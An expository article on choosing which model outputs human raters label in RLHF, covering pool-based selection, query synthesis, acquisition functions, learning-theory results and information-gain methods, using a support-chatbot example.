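# Choosing which model outputs human raters label: synthesised queries and selection from a pool

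## What it means to choose outputs for human rating

Active learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing which examples a person should label. Unlabelled material is often free, but every label takes somebody's time. Settles (2010) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, the first large survey of the field, that marking up one minute of speech phoneme by phoneme can take nearly seven hours. Active learning lets a program pick the examples it trains on, in the hope that it will need fewer of them.

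The same shortage arises when developers train AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and training then pushes the system towards the outputs they prefer. People can't review every output, so a person or a program has to choose which ones they compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

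A query is the item sent for labelling, either one output or, more often, a pair of outputs to compare. The rater is the person who labels it. Theoretical papers use "oracle" for whatever returns the label, human or not. Many experiments replace the person with a simulated rater, which may be a reward function the experimenters already know or a language model acting as a judge.

### One labelling round

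A shop that sells headphones might train its support chatbot in rounds. Each round begins with a prompt, such as the customer message "My headphones stopped working after three weeks. What can I do?" (For a game-playing agent or a robot, it begins with a starting state instead.) The chatbot, called the policy in reinforcement learning, generates several candidate answers. A rule picks two of them, and a rater marks the better one. That label joins the training data of a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs by predicting how raters would judge them. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The next round starts with the updated chatbot.

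*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) implements a current version of the labelling half of this loop. For each prompt, 30 openly available language models each produce a response. A reward model estimates how good each response is and how uncertain that estimate is, and a selection rule then picks two responses. A language model acts as judge and compares them, and the reward model retrains on every label collected so far. Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs, and only one pair gets a label. The model to be trained on this data is not used until the dataset is complete.

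Christiano and colleagues had reason to keep choosing queries while the agent was learning. When they gathered all the queries at the start of training, in a test with simulated labels, the agent's behaviour moved away from anything the labels covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

To turn "A is better" into numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each response a hidden reward r and makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference:

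P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the answer that explains the warranty has reward 2 and the answer that only apologises has reward 1. The difference in quality between the two responses, called the quality gap, is 1, so raters should prefer the warranty answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only differences in reward matter. The probability is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.98 at a gap of 4.

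Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the collected labels most probable. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Without this correction, the formula implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap between two outputs' rewards is wide, whereas real people make mistakes at some constant rate. With it, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either output never exceeds 0.95, however wide the gap.

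### Where the query comes from

Settles sorts active learning into three settings by where the query comes from. In query synthesis, the program constructs a new item because its label would be informative; learning theorists call this a membership query. In pool-based selection, the program scores every item in an existing unlabelled set and sends the highest-scoring ones for labelling. In stream-based selection, the program decides whether to request a label for each item as it arrives.

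The headphone shop could use any of these methods. It could save a month of prompts with eight candidate answers for each, rank every possible pair, and send the top thousand pairs to its raters. This is pool-based selection, with the saved answers as the candidate pool. It could instead score each pair of answers as customers write in, sending the pair to raters if the score is above a threshold and discarding it otherwise. Or it could write two answers that no customer has received, adjusting the wording until the reward model scores them equally.

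The accept-or-reject version goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. They split creating a training example into two steps, drawing an item and paying for its label, and noted that drawing costs very little in fields such as speech recognition. A program can therefore draw many items and request labels only for those it is unsure about. They worried about invented items because the distribution of real items is usually unknown, so a program that chooses items freely may in effect assume a quite different one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a modern filter of the same type for clips of agent behaviour. Several reward models vote on which of two clips is better, and a disagreement score runs from 0 when they are unanimous to 1 when they split evenly. The filter discards pairs that score at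 or below a set threshold and sends the others to a person, continuing until the batch is full.

### Scoring a candidate

All three settings need an acquisition function, which scores how useful an item's label is likely to be. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which selects the item whose label the model is least sure of, because an easily guessed label adds little. For comparisons, that is the pair with a predicted probability nearest 0.5. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the information in a comparison that includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.20 when p is 0.73, as in the warranty example, and under 0.02 when p is 0.98. The other factor grows with how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model uses, so comparing two nearly identical responses gives little information even when p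 is 0.5.

A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what it has missed. Cohn and colleagues show this with a small neural network learning a target made of two separate regions. The initial random examples happened to miss the right-hand region entirely. The network then classified that side with full confidence, its zone of uncertainty lay wholly on the left, and ten more rounds of querying still left out the right side.

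The usual remedy is to train several models on the labels collected so far and query where they disagree. Older papers call this query-by-committee, while work on reward models usually calls it ensemble disagreement. For example, three reward models might all put the probability that raters prefer answer A at 0.5 for one pair of chatbot answers, but at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another pair. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling on the average cannot distinguish them. The standard deviation differs, at 0 for the first pair and about 0.33 for the second. The models agree that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer in the first pair, but at least two of them must be wrong about the second, and a label could show which.

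Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, each fitted to a random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they meant to show and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble that takes less compute, a set of small networks on top of one shared language model. They take the mean of the predictions as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. An acquisition function doesn't have to favour uncertain pairs, and two of their selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted quality gap. This fits poorly with the p(1 − p) argument, but they cite evidence that such pairs are good for fine-tuning the policy, which is a different aim from estimating rewards precisely.

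### From plain sampling to free optimisation

The classical settings were developed for documents, photographs and recordings that existed before anyone chose among them, whereas a chatbot's answers do not exist until somebody runs it. In *From Selection to Generation*, Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) write that language models extend active learning to "an effectively infinite search space", and they sort methods by whether the query lies inside or outside the original unlabelled set. That test works for prompts. For example, APE, one system they describe, falls clearly outside because it synthesises new prompts and sends them to human annotators. The test separates very little for responses, because answers sampled in the ordinary way are just as new as answers engineered to make the reward models disagree. It is more useful to ask whether anything steered generation towards informative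 responses, and how strongly.

Methods for choosing answers fall along a scale. At one end, the developer samples two answers from the policy and sends them to a rater. According to *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), this is the most common approach in academic papers. Further along, the developer samples many answers and uses an acquisition function to select among them. The acquisition function doesn't influence what the policy generates, but a larger pool is more likely to contain rare answers. An answer that the policy gives once in a thousand tries has about a 1% chance of appearing among ten samples and is almost certain to appear among ten thousand. If the acquisition function scores that answer highly, it goes to the rater, so selection from a very large pool can reach strange answers without any synthesis.

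Steered generation changes how answers are sampled. Feng and colleagues, who tested their method with a simulated rater, draw some pairs from two altered copies of the policy. One copy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^r, where r is the reward implied by training so far, and the other multiplies it by e^−r. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Relative to an answer with reward 0, an answer with reward 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely in the first copy and about 0.37 times as likely in the second. An answer that the policy could never give still has a probability of zero.

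In the most extreme form of query synthesis, the developer optimises the item directly instead of generating it with the policy, changing pixels, joint angles or words until the acquisition function's value stops rising. The resulting item may be unlike anything a model would produce, or unreadable to a person. In 1992, this procedure produced handwritten "characters" that human labellers could not recognise.

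### Three faults in a query

A query can be unlikely to occur in use, impossible for the rater to understand, or understandable but too close for the rater to decide. Each of these problems can occur without the others, though people often call all three "unrealistic".

Suppose one answer to the headphone customer explains the warranty, and the other refuses to help, in rhyming couplets, and insults the customer's taste in music. Any rater can choose between them in seconds. But the chatbot would almost never produce the second answer, so the label does little to help rank the answers it does give. This matters because, as *West-of-N* (2024) states, training applies the reward model to the policy's own responses, so it has to judge those well. A response like the second is usually called off-distribution, but the term is only clear if the reference distribution is stated. A question in Welsh,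 for example, may be routine in deployment but unlike anything the raters are used to. The reference also changes as training changes the policy, so a response that is rare today may be common in a month.

Now suppose the customer pastes in an error log, and the chatbot offers two different reset sequences, one that repairs the headphones and one that disables them for good. The chatbot gives such answers every day, and an audio engineer would see the difference at once, but a rater with no technical background couldn't tell which was better. Whether a query is unreadable therefore depends on who or what supplies the label. Settles describes a laboratory robot that synthesised its own experiments on yeast mutants, where the label was whether the yeast grew. The robot cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments, and every experiment could be labelled because the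 yeast would either grow or not, even if nobody understood the design.

Some pairs of outputs are too close to call, such as "You can return them within 30 days for a full refund" and "We give a full refund on returns within 30 days". Both are ordinary and clear, and a competent rater might choose differently from one day to the next. Plain uncertainty sampling tends to find such ambiguous queries because the predicted probability that a rater prefers one output to the other is close to 0.5.

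Christiano and colleagues gave their raters an interface that let them distinguish two of these faults. If a rater marked two clips as equally good, the pair stayed in the data and pulled the two predicted rewards together. If the rater said the clips were impossible to compare, the pair was left out of the data. Raters cannot report that a query is unlikely in use, because they don't see how often the policy behaves that way.

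The simulated rater in these experiments didn't need the "unable to compare" button, because it returned whichever clip had the higher true reward, or a tie. In the Atari game Q*bert, agents trained on its labels learned slowly but eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, while the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing and hard for people to evaluate, but they had only one run with human labels, so they can't be sure. The clips came from the agent's own play. If the suspicion is right, queries from a real underlying distribution may still make little sense to a person watching two seconds of them, although Settles holds that such queries are guaranteed to be sensible.

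## What theory proves about invented and selected queries

Learning theorists usually study a simpler task than ranking chatbot answers. Each item has one correct yes-or-no label, the rater always gives that label, and the theorist counts how many labels a program needs before it can predict the rest. (Comparisons between two outputs raise further problems and have their own theory.) Under these assumptions, theorists can calculate exactly how much a program gains by inventing its queries, though some of that gain disappears when the rater is a person.

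### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose the headphone shop wants to know how long an answer can be before raters call it too long. Length runs from 0 to 1, and raters accept every answer below some cut-off and reject every answer above it. The shop wants to narrow the cut-off's location to an interval no wider than 0.01.

If the shop can write an answer of any length, binary search takes seven queries. The first answer has length 0.5. If the rater rejects it, the cut-off is below 0.5 and the next answer has length 0.25. Otherwise, the next answer has length 0.75. Each label halves the interval, and seven halvings leave a width of 1/128, or about 0.008.

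The shop could run the same search on a pool of 200 saved answers. If their lengths run evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off lies in one of 201 gaps, each about 0.005 wide, and eight labels are enough to find the right gap. Labelling answers at random takes on the order of 100 labels, because only about one answer in 100 falls within 0.01 of the cut-off on a given side. Freund, Seung and colleagues call this the high-low game in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (1992) and show that the error after m queries falls like 2^−m with binary search and like 1/m with random examples. Almost all of the saving here comes from choosing what to label, and inventing the items saves one more label.

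Now suppose the rater can't tell whether an answer is too long when its length is within 1/16 of the cut-off, and guesses. Four correct labels shrink the interval to a width of 1/16. The cut-off and every later query lie inside that interval, so the last three of the seven labels are guesses. The search still ends with an interval 0.008 wide, but it has picked that interval at random from eight of the same size, so there is only a one in eight chance that it contains the cut-off. You can't detect this from the labels. A simulated rater that is given the cut-off would label all seven answers correctly, so the problem wouldn't appear in a simulation.

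A pool helps only if natural items are scarce near the cut-off. With 200 evenly spaced answers, 25 lie in the doubtful band, and binary search leads directly to them. If the shop's saved answers were all either two-line replies or full-page guides, the search would stop at the edges of the empty stretch between them, and every label would be reliable. The program could put the cut-off anywhere in that stretch without making a difference, because no real answer would fall there. Handwritten digits are somewhat like this, since few people write a character halfway between a 5 and a 7. A chatbot's answers to a single prompt may well crowd together instead.

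### Queries that no pool contains

Inventing queries helps much more when the rater's verdict depends on two features, such as length and formality, and a straight line separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the two approaches for this case, which theorists call learning a half-space. As the tolerated error rate ε shrinks, the number of labels grows like 1/ε in the worst case when the program selects from a pool, but only like ln(1/ε) when it can invent queries.

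Selecting from a pool works worst when the items lie on a curve such as a circle, because a line can separate any one item from all the rest. If raters would reject just one item in 1,000, each "acceptable" label rules out only one candidate line, and the search may need almost 1,000 labels. But a line that cuts off one item also cuts off a large area outside the circle. A point well outside the circle falls in the rejected area for nearly half of the candidate lines, so its label eliminates about half of them, and about ten such labels are enough. This works only if the program queries points that resemble nothing in the pool and the rater labels them correctly.

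Inventing queries doesn't always help. Suppose raters accept only answers within one narrow range of lengths, somewhere between 0 and 1. Almost every query gets a "no", and a "no" at one length gives almost no information about other lengths. Wang and Dughmi show that neither inventing queries nor selecting them from a pool achieves the fast logarithmic rate for intervals like this.

Baum and Lang used invented queries to train neural networks in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990). Each hidden unit in their networks divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the output depends on which side of each boundary an input falls. Finding the boundaries from examples alone can be intractable even with two hidden units. With queries, the program can start from one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". At least one boundary must cross the straight line between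 them, so the program queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After finding one point on a boundary, it searches for others nearby until it has enough to calculate the boundary's position. Baum proved that this approach can learn networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

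The experiments went much further than the proof. On target networks with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, ordinary backpropagation ran for 150 hours and got stuck with 90% of the training examples right, while query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, query learning found at least 197 of the 200 boundaries in each of five trials, with at least 98% accuracy. It also learned 200-bit parity (whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones) to 99.7% accuracy after finding 46 of the 200 boundaries. Random strings contain close to 100 ones, so the boundaries for very high or very low counts rarely matter.

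A program supplied all the labels in these experiments. Locating one point on a boundary to ten binary digits takes ten queries, and a boundary in 200 dimensions needs 200 points, so each hidden unit needs roughly 2,000 labels. The queries also fell between real inputs. Ordinary parity is undefined for a bit halfway between 0 and 1, so Baum and Lang had to extend the definition to strings with fractional entries, which a person wouldn't know how to label.

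### What only sampling can reveal

Binary search located the shop's cut-off to within 0.008 without using any answers the chatbot actually writes. But the shop wants correct predictions about the answers customers will receive. Perhaps 5% of those answers are one stock reply whose length falls inside the remaining 0.008 interval. The program has no label for that reply, and if it predicts the wrong one, it will be wrong about 5% of all answers.

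Theorists usually state this aim as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must reach an error rate below ε on new items from the same source, however those items are distributed. *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992), a thesis that includes joint work with Ronald Rivest, proved that invented queries can't reduce the total number of examples by more than a constant factor. Even a program that freely mixes random and invented examples needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) of them, or about 300 when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The result covers cut-offs, half-spaces, rectangles and any other class in which two different rules can be as nearly identical as you like.

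The proof starts with a program that uses few examples, then chooses two rules that disagree only in a region so small that the program almost never queries it. Next, it moves a share ε of the total probability onto a single point in that region. An invented query reveals an item's label but not how often the item occurs, so the program can discover this change only by drawing that point at random. All m random draws miss the point with probability (1 − ε)^m, and getting this probability below δ takes about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws.

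Inventing queries does reduce the number of labels needed if the developer knows in advance that items don't cluster too heavily. Eisenberg calls a distribution smooth if the share of items in any stretch of length a is at most s × a, for some known constant s. Binary search then needs log2(s/ε) queries, which is seven when s is 1 and ten when s is 10, for the same ε of 0.01. Learning from random examples alone still takes at least 75 examples with δ at 0.05.

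Wang and Dughmi's result is compatible with Eisenberg's because Eisenberg counts every example, while Wang and Dughmi count labels but not unlabelled samples. Both agree that the program needs some access to the distribution, since otherwise all the probability could sit on points it never queried. Wang and Dughmi's count is closer to a chatbot developer's costs, which come mainly from the ratings.

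Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, find that random samples and queries have similarly distinct roles in the setting Valiant originally described. There the program receives only acceptable items as examples, may invent queries, and must never accept an unacceptable item. It can learn half-spaces in two or more dimensions only if it uses queries, which Hanneke and colleagues call one of the rare cases where queries change what is learnable. With their method, the number of random samples still grows roughly like 1/ε, while the number of queries grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). Invented queries can therefore greatly reduce the amount of rating, but the developer still has to sample the policy to find out what it usually does.

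### From constructing queries to filtering them

An invented query can also be highly informative about something that doesn't matter. Freund and colleagues show this with two high-low games played at once. Suppose the headphone shop has one length limit for refund questions and another for repair questions, and half its customers ask each kind. A program that chooses queries only for how informative they are could spend all of them on the refund limit. Every label would halve the remaining interval, the most a yes-or-no answer can do. But the program would learn nothing about the repair limit, and if it picked at random among the rules that fit its labels, its overall error rate would never fall below one in six.

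Their remedy is to filter items from the real distribution, as Cohn and colleagues had proposed, using a committee of two rules. For each item, the program picks two rules at random from all those that fit the labels so far and requests a label only if they disagree. The two rules disagree half the time on an item that splits the remaining rules evenly, but only about 2% of the time on an item where 99% of the rules agree. In the high-low game, each query yields about 0.84 bits of information on average, however many games run at once, compared with 1 bit for binary search. Because the items come from real customers, half are repair questions, and the committee keeps disagreeing about them until the program has learned that limit too.

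Freund and colleagues prove that the error falls exponentially with the number of queries as long as each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average. In their setup, the committee disagrees exactly as often as a randomly picked rule gets an item wrong. When the error rate reaches 1%, the program therefore discards 99 items for every one it sends to the rater. It needs few labels because it looks at more and more unlabelled items to find each query. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes and that the correct rule is among those the program considers. Selecting queries by disagreement between reward models uses the same idea but lacks the guarantee, because three trained networks aren't a random draw from every rule that fits the labels.

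### Raters who don't know, or are wrong

In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) drop the assumption of a perfect rater, partly in response to a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum that produced unrecognisable handwritten characters. They define two kinds of imperfect answer. In a limited membership query, the rater may say "I don't know", but any label they give is correct. In a malicious membership query, the rater may give the wrong label without warning. In both cases an imaginary adversary picks the affected items, so a guarantee has to hold whichever items it picks.

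An "I don't know" option would help the headphone shop. By the fifth query at the latest, the rater would answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the program could stop or use its remaining queries to find the edges of the doubtful band. Under one of the standards that Angluin and colleagues use, the final rule may classify the "I don't know" items either way. They reason that if a person can't classify a blur between a 5 and a 7, it doesn't matter what the program does with it. This makes less sense for the two headphone reset sequences than for blurs, because a rater may not know which sequence is better even though one of them destroys the headphones.

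Wrong answers are harder to handle, especially when they persist. If a rater errs at random 10% of the time, the program can repeat the query and take a majority vote. Three independent answers cut the error rate to 2.8%, and five cut it to 0.9%. But repeating the query doesn't help if the rater always gives the same wrong answer to the same item. The program then has to compare the answers to related items and look for inconsistencies. Many human errors are probably persistent. A rater who believes a fluent but false statement about the warranty today will probably believe it tomorrow, and the next rater may believe it too.

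Angluin and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that cope with wrong answers, for instance for decision trees. Most of these algorithms also need equivalence queries, in which the program proposes a complete rule and someone must correctly confirm it or return a counterexample. The running time may also grow with the total size of the set of badly answered items. This is practical when raters are wrong about a few items, but not when they are unreliable across a wide range of them. If items have 20 yes-or-no features and raters are unreliable on an eighth of all possible items, the set has 131,072 entries.

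Other raters can't answer at first but can later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" who comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. She may put off deciding until she has seen several such pages, then settle on a rule for all of them. Earlier user studies had observed this behaviour. In the paper's model, each new query from the unfamiliar region has a probability β of prompting the decision, after which the rater labels the whole region correctly. This adds on the order of 1/β queries, so if β is 0.05, the rater will say "I don't know" about 20 times on average before deciding. A program that avoids similar items after the first "I don't know" would never prompt the decision. If the region is rare enough, though, the program may finish without needing it.

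### Small changes to real items

A program could avoid strange queries by inventing only items that closely resemble real ones. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) give the example of medical diagnosis in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*. A program that invents a patient record from scratch might produce gibberish, but a doctor can probably make sense of a real record with a few entries changed. The paper represents each item as a list of n yes-or-no features and calls a query r-local if it differs from some randomly drawn example in at most r features. The value of r can range from 0, where the program has only its random examples, to n, where it can invent any item.

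Changing even one feature of an item can reveal part of the rule used to label it. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) describes a rule that accepts an item if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. Given an item that clearly satisfies just one list, the program changes each feature in turn and queries the result. Any change that turns a "yes" into a "no" identifies a condition on that list. The headphone shop could similarly take a good answer, delete a different sentence each time, and ask whether each shortened version is still acceptable. An answer of 20 sentences would need 20 labels, and the rater could read every version.

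Awasthi and colleagues prove that a program can learn several richer classes, including some decision trees, with on the order of log n changes. Their results assume that changing one feature alters an item's probability by at most a constant factor. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* allows any distribution and shows that no fixed number of changes then helps with learning decision trees. For some other classes, including finite automata, even n^0.99 changes don't help.

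The theory also assumes that a small change leaves an item easy to judge. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* says only that items similar to natural ones will "hopefully" look natural to people. If each change can make an item half as common, ten changes to a record with 1,000 features can make it about 1,000 times rarer. Even a single change can produce nonsense, such as a record that lists a patient as both male and pregnant. When raters compare an answer with a slightly altered copy, both may be readable but too similar to rank.

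### Outputs too rare for the pool

Pools and local queries both start from items the developer already has, so they can miss rare outputs. An output that occurs once in 10,000 samples has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a pool of 1,000, because 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.905. The developer needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by Eisenberg's formula with ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.05. The acquisition function then has to pick that output from the 30,000. It may fail to, because a model can be fully confident about a region where it has no labels, as the two-region example from Cohn and colleagues showed.

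Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, point out that finding one example of a rare class can use up the whole labelling budget. They return to the interval problem, in which raters accept only items within a narrow range. If the range covers 1% of items, a program that picks items at random for labelling needs about 100 labels on average to find the first accepted one. Binary search can then locate each end of the range to within 0.001 using ten more labels. Inventing queries doesn't help find that first item, because the program has no information about where the range is.

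Beygelzimer and colleagues propose letting people search for examples as well as label them, since a person might know where to look. Someone building a hate-speech filter, for instance, can find plenty of hate speech with a simple web search, whereas a random batch of text will probably contain none. Their algorithm starts with very simple rules and prompts a person for an example that all the rules still under consideration get wrong. If the person finds one, the algorithm moves to a more complex set of rules and returns to ordinary label queries, then requests another search when those are finished. To learn a rule made of k separate intervals to within an error of ε, it needs at most k + log2(1/ε) searches, or about ten for three intervals and an error of 1%. Labelling without search can need exponentially more queries.

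These guarantees assume that a person will find a counterexample whenever one exists, so the program treats an empty search as proof that there are none. But an employee who fails to provoke the chatbot into insulting a customer may not have thought of the right message. Some counterexamples are also much less useful than others. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that one right at the edge of a wrongly placed interval gives no useful information about other items. A counterexample also doesn't show how common the problem is. An editor who finds hate speech that got past the filter has to sample the filter's ordinary traffic to learn how often that happens.

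## What theory says about which two outputs to compare

A rater may be unable to tell which of two outputs is better, so a theory of comparisons needs to model the rater as well as what the program doesn't know. Most theories begin with a large set of candidate reward functions, each with some probability of being the right one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater with a given reward function would prefer one output to the other. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies every candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. The theories differ on which pair would make the next answer most useful.

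### Ruling out the most candidates

Volume removal picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidates on average. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe using it to synthesise pairs of robot movements, with an optimiser that adjusts the starting position and the control inputs to raise the score. The "volume" is the candidates' total probability before rescaling, which starts at 1. If the candidates give answer A an average probability of p_A, then hearing "A" leaves a volume of p_A and removes 1 − p_A. Averaging over the two possible answers gives:

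expected volume removed = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 1 − p_A² − p_B²

This is largest, at 0.5, when p_A and p_B are both 0.5. With two options, volume removal therefore amounts to uncertainty sampling on the candidates' average prediction.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the formula has an absurd solution. Suppose the rater chooses among K options. The average probabilities of the K answers sum to one, and the squares of K numbers that sum to one add up to at least 1/K, with the minimum when all the numbers are equal. No query can therefore score above 1 − 1/K. If the K options are identical, every candidate gives each of them a probability of 1/K, and the query reaches that maximum. But the answer then multiplies every candidate's probability by the same 1/K, and rescaling puts them all back where they were. The rater has spent time on a query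 that couldn't teach the program anything. (The printed proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages. Identical options reach the maximum either way, but only the second version matches the formula that the program computes.)

Volume removal had still worked well in earlier robotics experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to optimisers getting stuck in the problem's many local optima, some of which are informative queries. A better optimiser could therefore produce worse queries. The risk is greatest with query synthesis, because a program that constructs both outputs can always make them identical. A randomly sampled pool will rarely contain a pair of identical outputs.

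Near-copies cause almost as much trouble. In an example from the same paper, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and the person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s. Volume removal can lead the robot to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, because the answer would split the range in half. This is the same binary search as in the headphone shop, and it fails for the same reason.

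### Subtracting the rater's uncertainty

The remedy that Bıyık and colleagues propose is to choose the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, given that candidate)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for an even chance, 0.47 bits for a 90% chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the rater will answer. The second is the uncertainty the rater would have after reading the two outputs, averaged over the candidate reward functions. The best query is one whose answer the program can't predict but the rater can give confidently.

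Three queries show the difference between the two scores. In each of them the candidates' average probability for option A is 0.5.

| What the candidates predict | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are indifferent between A and B | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half are certain of A, half are certain of B | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
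| Half give A a probability of 0.9, half give B 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal uses only the candidate reward models' average prediction, so it gives the same score to any pairs of outputs with the same average. Information gain also depends on how much the models disagree, so it is closely related to ensemble disagreement. For example, if three reward models put the probability that a rater prefers the first output at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the information gain is 0.35 bits. If all three put it at 0.5, the average is the same but the information gain is zero.

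To apply the same arithmetic to the robot's speed, suppose a movement's reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the speed the person prefers. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s then has a quality gap of at most 0.2, so even a person with a firm preference picks the speed they prefer only 55% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s also splits the range at 5, but most people could answer it easily, and it gives about 0.74 bits. The robot would need roughly 100 answers to the first query to learn as much as from one answer to the second. Calculating information gain takes about as much computing as calculating volume removal, and people in a small user study found the resulting queries easier.

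Adding an "About Equal" button is a weaker remedy. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, the rater has trouble noticing differences below a threshold, which their simulations set to 1. At that setting, the formula predicts that a rater shown two identical outputs will press "About Equal" 46% of the time and pick each output 27% of the time. Identical outputs then remove a volume of 0.64, just below the new maximum of 0.67, so they are no longer the best possible query. They still remove more than a query on which half the candidates are certain of A and half are certain of B, which stays at 0.5 because nobody would press "About Equal". Information gain ranks these two queries correctly with or without the button.

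### One query at a time

Finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so these methods pick the best next query and repeat. For volume removal, Bıyık and Sadigh extended an existing guarantee to batches. Their method sends the rater b queries at a time. It removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy, using at most b × ln(1/ε) times as many queries. For batches of ten and an ε of 0.05, that is about 30 times as many. The bound is loose because the proof assumes that nine of the ten queries in each batch remove nothing.

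The guarantee also bounds the volume removed rather than the amount learned. Ten queries with identical options would remove 99.9% of the volume but leave the candidates' probabilities unchanged. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) accept in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that we can therefore infer little about learning from the guarantee. They also withdraw a similar guarantee that the 2019 paper had claimed for information gain. That guarantee relied on diminishing returns, meaning that a query never provides more information after other queries than it would alone. This is true on average over the possible answers, but one surprising answer can make the next query more valuable than before.

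Surprises matter for deciding when to stop as well. Both papers subtract a cost from each query's information gain, so the program picks the pair with the highest value of

information gain − cost

The cost can represent the rater's time, how many similar queries they have already seen, or how hard the query is to interpret. One cost that Bıyık and colleagues tested is lower when the two outputs differ mainly in one feature, such as two arm movements that differ in speed but keep the same distance from obstacles. Someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a rater's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used simulated users to set the trade-off between information and cost.

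Under their stopping rule, the session ends as soon as the best available query costs more than it is worth. They argue that, with diminishing returns, no later query can be worth more than the best one is now, so any longer sequence of queries would also cost more than it is worth. But the 2019 proof assumes the later queries are fixed in advance, whereas a real program chooses them after receiving the earlier answers.

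Suppose the headphone shop is 90% sure that its raters care most about accuracy, and gives a 5% chance each to politeness and brevity. It has two queries, which raters answer without error. The first separates accuracy from the other two and is worth 0.47 bits. The second separates politeness from brevity and is worth 0.29 bits now, but a full bit if the first answer rules out accuracy. If each query costs 0.48 bits, the shop stops immediately under the rule. But if it asks the first query, and asks the second only when the first answer rules out accuracy, it gains 0.57 bits on average for an average cost of 0.53. The rule is a reasonable shortcut, but it can lead the shop to stop too early.

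### Designs for a linear reward

Statisticians have an older approach, called optimal design, which they developed for planning experiments. It suits a linear reward model, in which an output's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the shop describes each answer by its detail and its warmth. If one answer has one more point of detail than another and the same warmth, their feature difference is (1, 0). Each comparison adds a matrix to a running total called the information matrix:

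p(1 − p) × (feature difference) × (feature difference)ᵀ

D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the total information matrix. With two features, the plausible weights form an ellipse whose area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights.

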